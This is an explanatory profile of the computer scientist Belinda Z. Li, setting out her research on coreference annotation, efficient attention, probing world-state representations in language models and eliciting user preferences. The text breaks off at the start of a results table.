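# Belinda Z. Li: her career and research, from Facebook AI to MIT

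## What did Belinda Z. Li study and build before MIT?

Belinda Z. Li is a computer scientist who studies what language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, represent internally about the world, their users and themselves. She earned her first degree at the University of Washington (2015 to 2019), spent a little over a year as a software engineer at Facebook AI, and joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in September 2020 as a doctoral student of Jacob Andreas. There she looked for representations inside language models of the situations a text describes, built systems that ask people what they want, and trained models to explain their own computations. She was still a PhD candidate according to the announcement of a Chicago talk on 9 March 2026, UChicago CS's *World Models, User Models, and Self Models in AI Systems* (2026). She had recently completed the doctorate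 according to the undated notice of a later seminar, Argonne National Laboratory's *World Models, User Models and Self Models in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Her honours include a Rising Stars award in electrical engineering and computer science and the Clare Boothe Luce and National Defense Science and Engineering graduate fellowships.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given a passage with a word missing, at the end or in the middle, it computes a probability for every word that might fill the gap. With enough training, it can also write, answer questions and follow instructions. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers, called a representation or activation, and revises it at every layer. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. In a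 transformer, an operation called attention updates each token's representation using those of other tokens, so "bank" gets different numbers beside "river" than beside "loan".

Training a model from scratch is expensive, so developers usually fine-tune a finished one, which means training it further on a smaller, specific set of examples. A few thousand labelled film reviews can be enough to make a general model fairly accurate at classifying reviews as favourable or unfavourable. Around 2019 the usual starting point was BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks in a text rather than continuing it. Most of Li's research at Facebook involved BERT or a close relative.

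### University of Washington, 2015 to 2019

Li entered the University of Washington through its Robinson Center for Young Scholars. According to her alumni profile, UW Robinson Center's *Belinda Li*, she attended the Early Entrance Program and its Transition School, which bring students to the university before they would have finished high school. Li's CV of December 2023 lists a Bachelor of Science in computer science, magna cum laude, with a 3.95 GPA. It also lists a National Merit scholarship in 2016, regular places on the dean's list, and support from the Denice Dee Denton Scholars Endowment in 2018–2019. Starting in autumn 2017, she was a teaching assistant for four terms, once in software design, twice in probability and statistics, and once in discrete mathematics.

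Before she worked on language, Li spent the summer of 2016 as a research assistant in "UW Biological Structures", according to her CV dated December 31, 2020 (Li 2020). From January 2018 to June 2019, she worked in the group of Luke Zettlemoyer, a professor who works on natural language processing.

The paper from that group appeared in 2020 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), after she had left for Facebook. It is about coreference resolution, which means working out which expressions in a text refer to the same thing. Training data for this task are expensive because an annotator has to follow each person or object through a long document. Active learning reduces this cost. A program selects the expressions about which the partly trained model is least certain, a person labels only those, and training resumes with the new labels.

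Earlier systems of this kind only asked annotators whether two expressions meant the same thing. In *Active Learning for Coreference Resolution using Discrete Annotation*, Li, Stanovsky and Zettlemoyer (2020) also asked annotators who answered no where the thing in question first appears in the text. Their example is a news sentence about "a volcano in Mexico, known to locals as Po-po", in which the model has wrongly matched "Po-po" with "locals". Answering no rules out only that match, while the follow-up answer, "a volcano in Mexico", identifies the correct one. The annotator has often already worked out this answer in order to say no.

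The extra answer also takes little time to collect. Li and her co-authors timed seven annotators, all with some background in the field, over eight half-hour sessions. The first, yes-or-no question took about 16 seconds and the follow-up another 16. The follow-up took 28 seconds when asked on its own, so asking the yes-or-no question first still saves time whenever the answer is yes. Labelling an average document in their test material completely by pairs would take 15,050 questions. With the new question, it would take 201 questions and 2.6% of the time.

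The second change was to how the method chose which expressions to ask about. Suppose the model divides its probability evenly between two earlier expressions as the match for "it". If the model has already grouped those two as references to the same volcano, asking which one matches would waste the annotator's time. Li and colleagues therefore added up the probabilities within each cluster of matching expressions. One version of the method then chose the expression with the highest entropy over clusters, meaning the one whose probability was spread most evenly among them.

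Accuracy is measured by an F1 score, which combines the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of right answers that it finds, on a scale to 100. The new method's lead over yes-or-no questions was widest, at about 4 points, with more than 15 minutes of annotation per document. With roughly 315 hours of annotation in total, the new method scored 57.08 and yes-or-no questions scored 54.27. Without the cluster probabilities, the new method still reached 56.49, so most of the gain came from the extra question.

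The main experiment, though, used simulated annotators. The timings came from people, but the answers came from a fully labelled English dataset, so they were all correct. Real annotators make mistakes, and they have more room for error when choosing freely among all earlier expressions than when answering yes or no. In *Adapting Coreference Resolution Models through Active Learning*, Yuan, Xia and colleagues (2021) also considered the effort of reading, using both human and simulated annotators. They found that labelling several expressions within one document worked better than spreading the questions over many.

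### Facebook, 2018 to 2021

Li held three posts at Facebook. From June to August 2018, while still a student, she was a software engineering intern on the Bot Detection/Traffic Quality team, where she worked on recognising automated accounts from mouse movements. From August 2019 to September 2020 she was a full-time software engineer on the AI Integrity team ("integrity" was Facebook's word for dealing with abuse such as hate speech and misinformation). According to her July 2021 CV, she returned to the same team as a research intern from June to August 2021, a year into her doctorate.

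According to her CV, the full-time job was as a software engineer in Facebook AI Applied Research. This group was separate from Facebook AI Research, the company's basic research laboratory, where the CV lists no post. Part of the job was product work. She built multilingual representations of Facebook posts that combined text with images, and the company used them against hate speech. She wrote in her 2020 CV that they improved offline measures of hate-speech prevalence by 25% and became the third most important model feeding the live classifier. Li described the year on an older homepage as one of applying current research to such problems. She also published a good deal that year.

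### Linformer

*Linformer* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) is the most technical of these publications. It addresses the computing resources that attention requires on long texts. Sinong Wang was the first author and Li the second.

In attention, the network turns each token's representation into three shorter lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one token with the keys of all tokens, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the average of the values with those weights. For a text of n tokens, with queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, each d numbers long, the calculation is

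softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where softmax is the step that makes the weights. The table of weights has n rows and n columns, one entry for every pair of positions. Doubling the length of the text therefore quadruples the table.

Wang and his co-authors first checked how much information such tables hold. Using two trained models of the BERT family, they computed the tables for 10,000 sentences at a length of 512 tokens and broke each table into components ordered by size. The largest components held most of the information, especially in the higher layers. Such a table is approximately low-rank, meaning that a few basic rows, mixed in different proportions, can nearly reproduce every row.

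If so, most of the n² entries are redundant, and Linformer avoids computing them. Before any comparison takes place, a learned matrix E with k rows and n columns compresses the n keys into k blended keys, and a second matrix F does the same for the values. The calculation becomes

softmax(Q(EK)ᵀ / √d) · (FV)

Linformer keeps all n queries, so every token still gets its own result, but it compares each query with only k keys, which reduces the table to n × k entries. With k fixed, the amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. At n = 4,096 and k = 256, full attention makes about 16.8 million comparisons (4,096 × 4,096), while Linformer makes about 1.05 million (4,096 × 256), a sixteenth as many.

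The whole network did not become sixteen times faster at that length, because the compression takes work too and the other parts of a transformer do not shrink. On a single graphics processor, with k = 256, Wang and colleagues measured these gains:

| Tokens (n) | Comparisons, full attention | Comparisons, Linformer | Speed-up | Memory saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 262,144 | 131,072 | 1.3× | 1.5× |
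| 4,096 | 16.8 million | 1.05 million | 3.2× | 13× |
| 65,536 | 4.29 billion | 16.8 million | 18× | 52× |

Linformer was about as accurate as a standard model. On four classification tasks, including identifying the sentiment of film reviews and judging whether two questions mean the same thing, the standard model averaged 92.25% and Linformer with k = 256 averaged 92.08%. A version that used a single compression matrix throughout the network averaged 92.30%. The paper also proves that suitable matrices exist for any chosen margin of error, but only the experiments support using a k as small as 256.

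Those experiments provide less evidence about long texts than the speed figures suggest. The speed measurements ran to 65,536 tokens, but on random data. The classification tests used models built for 512 or 1,024 tokens, and the blank-filling test stopped at 4,096. None of these tests measured whether the compressed keys keep one decisive detail from page 80 of a long document.

Linformer's second limit, which came to matter more, was that it was hard to use in models that write text. Such a model must predict each word from earlier words only, and ordinary attention ensures this by blanking out the entries for later positions. Linformer's blended keys each mix early and late positions, so the later ones can't be blanked out separately. *Efficient Transformers* (2020), a survey of the field, pointed out this difficulty within months. Wang and Li's team had tested only models that fill in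 blanks, but the models that soon dominated write from left to right. The widely used FlashAttention (2022) keeps all n² comparisons and saves time by moving less data between a chip's memories. Some large models since 2025 combine ordinary attention layers with linear or sparse ones that need less computation.

### Questions, claims and 500 small tasks

Li, Min and colleagues (2020) also worked on speed in *Efficient One-Pass End-to-End Entity Linking for Questions*, which Li presented at a workshop of Facebook AI's language summit in August 2020 and published at the EMNLP conference that November. Entity linking means finding the names in a text and matching each to the right database entry. Given "when did shaq come to the nba?", the program should find the Wikipedia articles on Shaquille O'Neal and the basketball league, even though the names aren't capitalized. Li's system, ELQ, computes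 a list of numbers in advance for each Wikipedia article from its title and opening lines. It then runs the question through BERT once, uses the result to locate and represent the names, and picks the articles whose numbers match best. On one standard set of questions, it scored 87.4 F1, compared with 74.7 for the previous best system. It was also about twice as fast as BLINK, a comparable neural system that needs several passes.

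ELQ looks things up, but in *Language Models as Fact Checkers?* (2020), Lee, Li and colleagues tried to check claims without a search step. Nayeon Lee, a student at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology who was then at Facebook, led the work. Fact-checking systems of the time searched Wikipedia for evidence and then compared it with the claim. Lee's team instead blanked out the last named entity in the claim and had BERT fill the gap from what it had absorbed in training. A classifier then compared the original sentence with the refilled one and chose between "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". This method was right 49% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, 48.8% for the standard baseline with a search step, and 68% and later 77% for the best systems with search.

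By comparison, BERT fine-tuned to classify the claims directly, without blanks, reached 57%. The errors show one reason for the gap. Given "Tim Roth was born in" and a blank, BERT supplied "London" where the claim had 1961, because Wikipedia puts birth years in brackets after the name and uses "born in" for places. Lee and colleagues concluded that the form of the training text largely determines how one has to query a model. For *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), researchers used no blanks and instead instructed chat models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 to label statements true or false, with "no verdict" as a third option.

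The last of these projects, *Quantifying Adaptability in Pre-trained Language Models with 500 Tasks* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021), connects her work at Facebook AI and MIT. Li worked on it with Andreas at MIT and four researchers at Meta AI (formerly Facebook AI), including Zettlemoyer. It appeared at the NAACL conference in 2022. The team wanted to know what makes a new task easy or hard for a trained model to learn. Existing benchmarks held about ten tasks each, so the team generated 500. Some were simple, such as giving a word's opposite or a person's father, and some only required memorizing random pairs of words. Others combined simple tasks, such as naming the occupation of a person's father.

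They compared fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole model, with prompt-tuning, which leaves the model unchanged and trains only 100 artificial tokens placed before every input. With 1,000 examples, fine-tuning could memorise even random word pairs perfectly after about 20,000 training steps, while prompt-tuning needed more than 200,000 steps to make any visible progress. On simple tasks with words that neither had seen in training, fine-tuning scored 46.9% and prompt-tuning 42.6%, so a method can generalise tolerably without being able to memorise. The gap was wider on combinations of tasks, at 39.5% against 28.1%.

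## What did her MIT research find about how language models represent the world?

Li began her doctorate in Andreas's Language and Intelligence group during the pandemic. The group builds systems that learn from human guidance and can communicate with their users, according to Zewe's profile of Andreas, *Learning the language of machine learning* (2026). In 2022, MIT CSAIL, the institute's computer science and AI laboratory, listed Li and her later co-author Evan Hernandez among the group's five doctoral students.

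An Ida M. Green Memorial Fellowship supported her first year. In 2021 she won the Clare Boothe Luce and National Defense Science and Engineering fellowships, as well as one from the National Science Foundation, which she declined, according to her CV of December 2023. The Luce fellowship pays for two years, and she deferred it until her existing award ran out, according to MIT News' *Aziza Almanakly, Belinda Li receive Clare Boothe Luce Graduate Fellowship for Women*. Andreas told MIT News that within six months she had "basically started running a mini-lab of her own". She received her master's degree in February 2023 and was a teaching assistant for MIT's natural language processing course that autumn. In 2022–2023 she sat on the committee that negotiated the Graduate Student Union's first contract.

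In the same MIT News article, Li described her research as the question "what exactly do LMs [language models] know about the external world?" Her papers partly answer it by showing that models trained only on text compute rough representations of the situation a text describes, and that changing those representations changes what the models write.

### Beakers and text adventures

Suppose a story mentions a chest containing only a key, and continues "You pick up the key". The chest is now empty, although no sentence says so, and the story can't sensibly continue with someone taking an apple out of it. The facts true at a given point in a text are its world state. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text has no access to such facts and so cannot learn meaning. Li, Nye and Andreas responded to this argument with an experiment in *Implicit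 Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021).

The team used text from two sources, Alchemy and TextWorld. Alchemy consists of instructions, written by people, for draining, pouring and mixing coloured liquids. Each text begins with the contents of every beaker ("the first beaker has 2 green"), so a reader can work out exactly what each beaker holds after every instruction. TextWorld generates text adventures in which a player opens containers, picks things up and unlocks doors. Some facts in these games stay unknown because the player hasn't explored everything. The team fine-tuned two transformers, BART and T5, to continue these texts, without ever giving the models the world states.

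They then froze each model and trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a chosen fact from the model's representations. To test the fact "the first beaker has 2 green", they ran that sentence through the model and averaged the resulting lists of numbers. They also averaged the model's representations of the words that introduced the first beaker in the text. The probe used these two averages to predict whether the fact was true by the end of the text. The probe was linear, so it could only weight and add numbers. A more powerful classifier might have worked out the beaker's contents itself, and its success would then have revealed little about the language model.

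For T5, the probe gave these results on texts it had not seen in training:

| Source of the prediction | Alchemy: beakers right | Alchemy: whole states right | TextWorld: objects right | TextWorld: whole states right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, general training and fine-tuning | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| T5, general training only | 74.1% | 4.3% | 94.3% | 38.9% |
| Transformer trained only on these texts | 62.8% | 1.5% | 81.2% | 14.4% |
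| Untrained transformer | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Guess that nothing has changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Guess the most frequent final state | 32.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

Guessing that nothing has changed is already right for 62.7% of beakers, so the scores for single beakers and objects are less impressive than they look. The gap between the models and this guess is much clearer for whole states, where one wrong fact counts as failure. General training on ordinary text mattered more than fine-tuning, since T5 did nearly as well on single beakers before it had seen any Alchemy text as it did afterward.

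In Alchemy, the probe could read a beaker's final contents from the numbers representing the words that had introduced that beaker, especially the colour word. Words about other beakers were almost useless. So the numbers for "green" in the opening description also reflected what later instructions had done to the liquid. This is possible because the part of BART and T5 that reads the input processes the whole text in both directions. In TextWorld, reading an object's state from mentions of a different object lowered the probe's score by only a few points.

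A probe can find information in a model's representations, but it can't show that the model uses that information when it writes. Li and her co-authors therefore changed the representations directly. They wrote two texts with the same opening, one ending with an instruction to empty the first beaker and the other with an instruction to empty the second. They then took the model's representations of the first text and replaced only those for the words introducing the second beaker with the corresponding ones from the other text. If the representations guide what the model writes, the model should now treat both beakers as empty and stop suggesting that anyone pour from either.

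Most of the instructions T5 generated from the mixture (75.4%) were possible with both beakers empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% from the two unmixed texts. For BART, the figure was 57.7%, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%. This is good evidence that the representations affect the output, at least in worlds with a few objects. Li and colleagues left open whether the models' mistakes come from wrong representations or from some later step.

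### Supplying the missing facts

In her master's thesis, *Measuring and Manipulating State Representations in Neural Language Models*, Li described a procedure for separating two kinds of failure. A model may infer the wrong world state, or it may infer the right one and still write a sentence that contradicts it. She found that a little direct training on world states can help with the first kind.

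The method comes from *Language Modeling with Latent Situations* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2022), a second paper with Maxwell Nye, published at an ACL conference in 2023. The paper trained BART to predict the next sentence and also to write out the current facts, such as which doors were locked, from the same internal representations. To do well at both tasks, the model has to encode those facts where the sentence predictor can use them.

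Writing such annotations by hand is slow, so the team supplied them for only 500 of 1,000 training examples. For the rest, the model proposed several descriptions of the situation, and the procedure kept the one that best fitted the text before it and best predicted the sentence after it. The share of possible moves that BART generated in TextWorld rose from 79.4% to 83.4%. Training on 10,000 unannotated examples gave 83.6%, so 500 annotations helped about as much as 9,000 extra texts. In her thesis, Li put the benefit at 1,000 to 9,000 examples in some cases. The standard errors on the TextWorld scores were 1.4 to 2.5 points, which is large relative to a four-point gain. The improvement was clearer on a test of whether short stories are physically plausible, where accuracy rose from 36.5% to 43.6%.

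Annotating everything in the game, including rooms the player had never seen, gave 78.0%, no better than annotating nothing. Annotating only the facts that the player knew and that were relevant to the next move gave 81.5%.

With Hernandez, Li moved from training a model on facts to inserting them while it runs. Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, which appeared at the COLM conference in 2024, called their method REMEDI. It takes the representation of a name, h_entity, and the representation of a phrase such as "plays the oboe", h_attr, and computes a replacement for the first:

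z = h_entity + W·h_attr + b

Training adjusts the matrix W and the list of numbers b until the language model, with z in place of the original, writes text that agrees with the new fact.

They tested REMEDI on GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. Given a biographical sentence containing evidence of someone's occupation, GPT-J ranked the right occupation first 55% of the time. Also inserting the sentence through REMEDI raised this to 71%. For invented facts, such as the footballer Megan Rapinoe playing tennis, the edit worked in 98.2% of cases, compared with 80.2% when the fact was stated in the prompt. However, the edits had side effects. After an edit changed the mathematician Leonhard Euler's field to opera, GPT-J also gave his birthplace as Venice.

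REMEDI was much weaker as a probe. Hernandez and colleagues used it to predict when GPT-J would ignore a fact in its prompt. It scored 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the actual errors. The other probes scored lower, but a classifier trained on labelled errors scored 0.93.

In *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) updated a collection of facts stored outside the model. When a new article arrives, such as a report of Queen Elizabeth II's death, their system rewrites outdated facts or marks them as false. This raised accuracy on questions about changing facts by 6 to 13 points over ordinary retrieval, but did not improve accuracy when the system had to infer a change through several steps.

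### How a model follows a shuffle

The beaker experiments showed that a model's representations hold the outcome of a series of events, but they did not show how the model computes it. Li, the MIT undergraduate Zifan Carl Guo and Andreas studied that process with shuffled objects in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, a 2025 paper that appeared at the ICML conference.

Take three objects in the order A B C and make four moves:

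| Move | Order afterwards | Swaps so far |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C | 0 |
| 1. Swap places 1 and 2 | B A C | 1 |
| 2. Swap places 2 and 3 | B C A | 2 |
| 3. Swap places 1 and 3 | A C B | 3 |
| 4. Send the first object to the end | C B A | 5 |

(The last move counts as two swaps, because it takes two to produce it.)

A person would keep the current order in mind and update it after every move. This is awkward for a transformer, which works on all positions at once and has a fixed number of layers. Processing a hundred moves one after another would take about a hundred layers, and the main model in these experiments, Pythia-160M, has twelve.

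But one can also combine the moves before applying them. Moves 1 and 2 together send the first object to the end, whatever the objects are. Moves 3 and 4 together swap the first two places. Applying these to A B C gives B C A and then C B A, the same answer as before. Each round doubles the number of moves combined, so four moves take two rounds and a hundred take seven. Li and her co-authors call this the associative algorithm, after the property of multiplication that lets one group factors freely as long as they stay in order.

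The second method they found, the parity-associative algorithm, first works out the parity of the rearrangement, meaning whether it takes an odd or even number of swaps. The four moves above add up to five swaps, so the final order must be one of the three that an odd number can produce: B A C, A C B or C B A. A model can work out the parity in its early layers by counting the moves that take an odd number of swaps. It then combines moves in groups, as before, to choose among the three remaining orders.

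The team generated a million sequences of 100 moves, with three objects and with five, and trained models to give the order after every move. Some trained models showed the marks of the first algorithm and some those of the second. Several kinds of evidence agreed on which was which:

- Activation patching means replacing an internal representation with one from another input to see whether the output changes. The team altered the first move of a sequence, then restored the original representations for an opening stretch of it at one layer. The deeper the layer, the longer the stretch they had to restore to get the original answer back, and the length grew roughly exponentially, as repeated doubling predicts. In the parity models, restoring a middle range of positions recovered part of the answer but not its parity.
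- Linear probes could read the parity from early layers of the parity models. In the others, they could read it only at the last layer or not at all.
- Some attention heads, the units that determine which earlier positions a token draws on, concentrated on odd moves. In a three-object parity model, the strongest such head favoured them at 90.1% of the sequence lengths tested. The highest figure in a model of the other type was 3.3%.
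- On longer sequences than those in training, the parity models went on getting the parity right after they had begun to get the order wrong. In the associative models, both failed at the same length.

The associative models also learned faster and generally handled longer sequences better. Chance partly determined which algorithm a model learned, since changing only the order of the training examples could switch it. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. Pythia models usually learned the associative algorithm if they had already been trained on ordinary text, and the parity algorithm if they had not. The team could also steer models to the parity algorithm by first training them to predict parity.

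A fixed number of layers is in principle enough to track three objects through a shuffle of any length. No such method is known for five objects, and many other problems, including evaluating logical expressions, can be translated into five-object shuffles. The models used the same two algorithms for three objects as for five. Li and colleagues say their tests check necessary conditions for each algorithm but don't prove that a model uses it. They also leave open whether models use either algorithm to process ordinary language.

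"Instead of following state changes step-by-step, the models organize them into hierarchies," Li said in MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025). Keyon Vafa, a Harvard postdoc who was not involved in the research, told MIT that it "makes significant progress in understanding how language models perform these tasks". His praise carries weight because he has also found limits in what models learn. At the same conference, he presented a study, described in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, in which predictive models mostly failed to apply what they had learned to a slightly different domain.

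### Objects in boxes

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) tested larger models on everyday sentences, without fine-tuning them for the task. Each prompt described seven boxes, then listed instructions to put objects in, remove them or move them. It ended with "Box 1 contains the", which the model had to complete.

Their results agree with Li's that the models did not update the situation event by event, but differ on what happened instead. Li's models merged moves across layers and arrived at the complete order. In CodeLlama-13B, probes at the last word detected whether an object was in the box in question with accuracy near 90%, where chance is 50%. Probes for which of all the boxes held each mentioned object stayed below 30%, where chance is about 12%. The model apparently gathers the relevant mentions all at once, and only after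 the box in question has been identified.

Tang and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the wording. Their instructions name the objects ("Remove the jar from Box 2"), so a model can look them up, while a shuffle mentions only positions. Training probably matters too, since Li's models had to give the full order after every move and CodeLlama never had to list all the boxes. The results also don't contradict the 2021 beaker paper, because CodeLlama reads from left to right. Unlike BART's and T5's, its representation of an early word can't include later events.

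The lookup strategy fails predictably because "remove" appears to mark the object as gone, regardless of which box the text names. For example, if the hat is in Box 3 and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0, a model may omit the hat from Box 3's contents. CodeLlama made this error in 84% of such cases, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B made it in 49%.

Long shuffles remain hard for some current models. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) tested ten models on five documents, each with 1,000 room swaps. Three models solved all five by reasoning alone, while five solved at most one. Written reasoning helps because the model can read back each intermediate result it writes, so it is not limited by its fixed number of layers. In 2025, Li pointed to adding layers as an alternative to written steps. With the associative algorithm, each extra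 layer would double the number of moves a model can follow.

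## How has she tried to make language models learn what a person wants?

Someone who tells a recommendation system that they like tennis articles may want tournament results or advice on their own serve. Few people can list everything they want, even in a longer description, let alone foresee the unusual cases in which it will matter. From 2022, alongside her research on world states, Li worked on systems that learn what users want by questioning them or accepting their corrections.

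In the main study, *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 asked the questions. Li led the study jointly with Alex Tamkin, who was then at Stanford and later joined the AI company Anthropic. They flipped a coin to decide the order of their names. The other authors were Noah Goodman of Stanford and Andreas. A revised version appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025.

### Questions instead of prompts

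The method is called generative active task elicitation, or GATE. GPT-4 receives a short description of the task and all the questions and answers so far, with an instruction to write the most informative next question. When the time is up, the transcript serves as the specification. GPT-4 reads it together with a new case and gives the probability that this user would say yes. The model needs no further training.

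Li and her co-authors describe the aim as minimising, on average over users,

α · C(s) + β · A(f, f̂(s))

Here s is the specification, C(s) is the effort it requires from the user, f is the user's own judgements, and f̂(s) is the model's predictions of them. A measures how far the two differ, and α and β set the trade-off between effort and accuracy. The experiments gave everyone up to five minutes and compared the predictions, rather than optimising this sum directly.

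The team tried three kinds of question: invented cases for the user to judge, yes-or-no questions, and open-ended ones such as what hobbies the user enjoys and why. One participant answered yes-or-no questions about when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. The participant said it was ethical to steal to feed a starving child. GPT-4 then asked about someone who could afford the bread but found the store closed, and the participant said no, because of the damage to the store. The participant then said yes to stealing to feed a large group of people in need. These answers are good evidence of how the participant would judge a theft out of hunger, but weaker evidence of how they would judge another test case, in which someone takes back bread that was stolen from them.

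The study had 388 participants, with 19 to 31 in each condition. After the first five minutes, each judged a full set of test cases: 16 articles they might read, 28 bread thefts, or 54 strings that might be valid email addresses. For comparison, some participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead of answering questions. In the article task, two more groups labelled real articles, which the system picked either at random or from each of 15 topic clusters in turn.

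The score was the probability that GPT-4 gave to the user's actual answer. If GPT-4 put the chance of a yes at 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the user said yes and 0.2 when the user said no. The team tracked how far this score rose with each minute of interaction and used the area under the curve, which is larger when a method learns early.

By this measure, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) found that open-ended questions did better than every alternative to GATE on the article and email address tasks, and about as well as written prompts on the bread theft task. They plotted the gains but didn't list the numbers. Part of the advantage was speed, since the lead after five minutes was not always statistically significant. Participants, who rated mental effort from 1 to 7, generally found answering questions less demanding than writing a prompt, especially when they only had to judge examples or say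 yes or no.

The ratings also suggest that people overestimate their own prompts. People who had described their taste in articles initially rated their description's coverage at 5.3 out of 7, but lowered the rating to 3.9 after seeing the test articles. In the email task, one participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". GPT-4's predictions for that task were slightly worse with written prompts than with no information, though this may be noise.

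People's answers to questions can mislead too. Another participant said no when asked whether an address should contain a period after the @ sign, then accepted "user@domain.edu". GPT-4 predicted that the participant would accept it, but the newer GPT-4o predicted that they would reject it. With GPT-4o making the predictions, open-ended questions were still ahead on articles but fell behind on email addresses.

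Which model asked the questions mattered less for accuracy. Mixtral, a model with public weights, did about as well as GPT-4 on articles, but it tended to fixate on one topic. It questioned one user at length about post-apocalyptic fiction. When the user asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked about running as a way to build resilience for emergencies.

All the participants spoke English and lived in the United States. The groups were too small to establish an advantage on the bread-theft task, which Li and colleagues call a very simplistic test of moral preferences. They also tried replacing the participants with GPT-4 playing invented people. These simulations predicted which methods would work best on articles and email addresses, but not on moral questions.

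### Calculating the next question

GATE instructs GPT-4 to ask informative questions but doesn't calculate how much a question is likely to reveal. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) added that calculation. Kunal Handa, a master's student at Oxford, led the work. Li had mentored him since July 2023, according to her CV, and she and Tamkin were joint last authors, the position usually given to supervisors.

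Their system, OPEN, divides the work between GPT-4 and a probability model. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter to a reader, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance. The probability model gives each feature a weight, positive if the user likes it and negative if not. An article's appeal is the sum of the weights of its features. The chance that the user prefers article a to article b is

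σ(θ · φ(a) − θ · φ(b))

where φ lists an article's features, θ holds the weights, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If both articles appeal equally, the chance is one half.

The weights are unknown at first, so the system keeps a large collection of guesses, which the paper calls personas. One persona might love science and dislike politics, and another the reverse. The guesses vary most for the features that GPT-4 ranked highest.

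Each question offers two options with two features each. Ten features make 45 such options and therefore 990 different pairs. For every possible question q, the system calculates the expected information gain:

EIG(q) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | q, y)]

H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty that Li had also used to choose questions in her coreference project, and y is the user's answer. The formula subtracts the uncertainty expected after the answer from the present uncertainty about the weights. If nearly all personas would choose the science article, asking about it would reduce that uncertainty very little. A good question is one on which the personas disagree and each is fairly sure of its choice.

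GPT-4 puts the selected question into ordinary language and writes two sample articles to go with it. After the user chooses one, the system gives more weight to the personas that made this choice likely, draws a new set of personas based on them, and calculates the next question.

About 40 people tested each version of the system by answering questions for five minutes and then choosing between two real *New York Times* articles 15 times. OPEN's predictions improved more than those of the alternatives. Its questions were better than GPT-4's own two-option questions, and its probability model made better predictions than GPT-4 from the same answers. The language model also helped, since people who had to read the questions as bare lists of features did significantly worse, and one reported being "thoroughly confused".

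The measure may favour OPEN, however. It counts how much accuracy improves from its level before the first answer, and OPEN starts at about chance because its initial weights centre on zero. GPT-4 may already have some information about which articles are popular, which would leave it less room to improve. When GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions worked far better than either kind of two-option question, but OPEN can't use free-form answers. Handa and colleagues tested only news recommendations and a fixed list of features.

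### Taking corrections in dictation and robotics

Li had worked on a related problem from June to August 2022, as a research intern at Microsoft Semantic Machines. With Jason Eisner, Adam Pauls and Sam Thomson, she studied people who dictate a text and change their minds halfway. Commercial dictation programs accept spoken edits, but only after set trigger words. In *Toward Interactive Dictation* (2023), Li and her colleagues wanted users to be able to interrupt their dictation with edits in any words they liked. If someone dictates a question about "the event on the 23rd" and then adds "on Friday the 23rd", the program has to recognise the addition as a correction and replace the earlier phrase.

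The system first separates dictation from commands, then corrects speech-recognition errors, and finally carries out the edit. No public data existed for the task, so the team recorded 1,320 dictation sessions containing 3,225 commands. Speakers held down a key while giving each command, then made the intended edit by hand to show the correct result.

A small model separated the speech correctly from beginning to end in 85.3% of cases, in about a tenth of a second. Carrying out the commands was harder. The team compared a fine-tuned T5 with the much larger GPT-3, and had each either write out the whole edited text or write a short program that makes the edit:

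| Model and output | Commands carried out correctly | Seconds per command |
|---|---|---|
| T5, short program | 28.3% | 1.3 |
| T5, whole text | 29.5% | 3.5 |
| GPT-3, short program | 38.6% | 5.3 |
| GPT-3, whole text | 55.1% | 6.9 |

The best version was too slow for live dictation and still failed on almost half the commands. GPT-3's times include an unknown delay for contacting an outside server. Li and her colleagues thought neither model was accurate enough, and they did not test the system with users.

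Li also contributed to two robot-learning papers led by Andi Peng, with the MIT roboticist Julie Shah as senior author. A robot that learns by imitating people may learn to rely on irrelevant details, such as the colour of the table. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (2024), software lists the objects the robot sees and their attributes, a language model selects those that matter for the instruction, and the robot learns from only those. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024) extends the method so that the selection also depends on the user's preferences.

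### Can a model find the missing fact?

Preferences are hard to use for testing how well a model asks questions, because no single question is the right one. As a student researcher at Google DeepMind, Li worked on a stricter test with Been Kim and Zi Wang. In *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025), every incomplete problem lacks one fact, and the model must choose the question that would supply it.

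Suppose Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the task is to work out how many she has now. If x₀ is the number she had at first and x₁ is the number she ate, the answer is y = x₀ − x₁. The text gives x₁ = 1 but not x₀, so the right question is how many eggs she had at first, and asking how many she ate would be useless. The benchmark contains school math problems written in words and in equations, logic puzzles about a person's traits, and planning problems about stacking blocks whose starting positions are only partly known.

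Experiments between June 2024 and March 2025 gave these results for four of the strongest models, without worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step:

| Model | Logic | Planning | Equations | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
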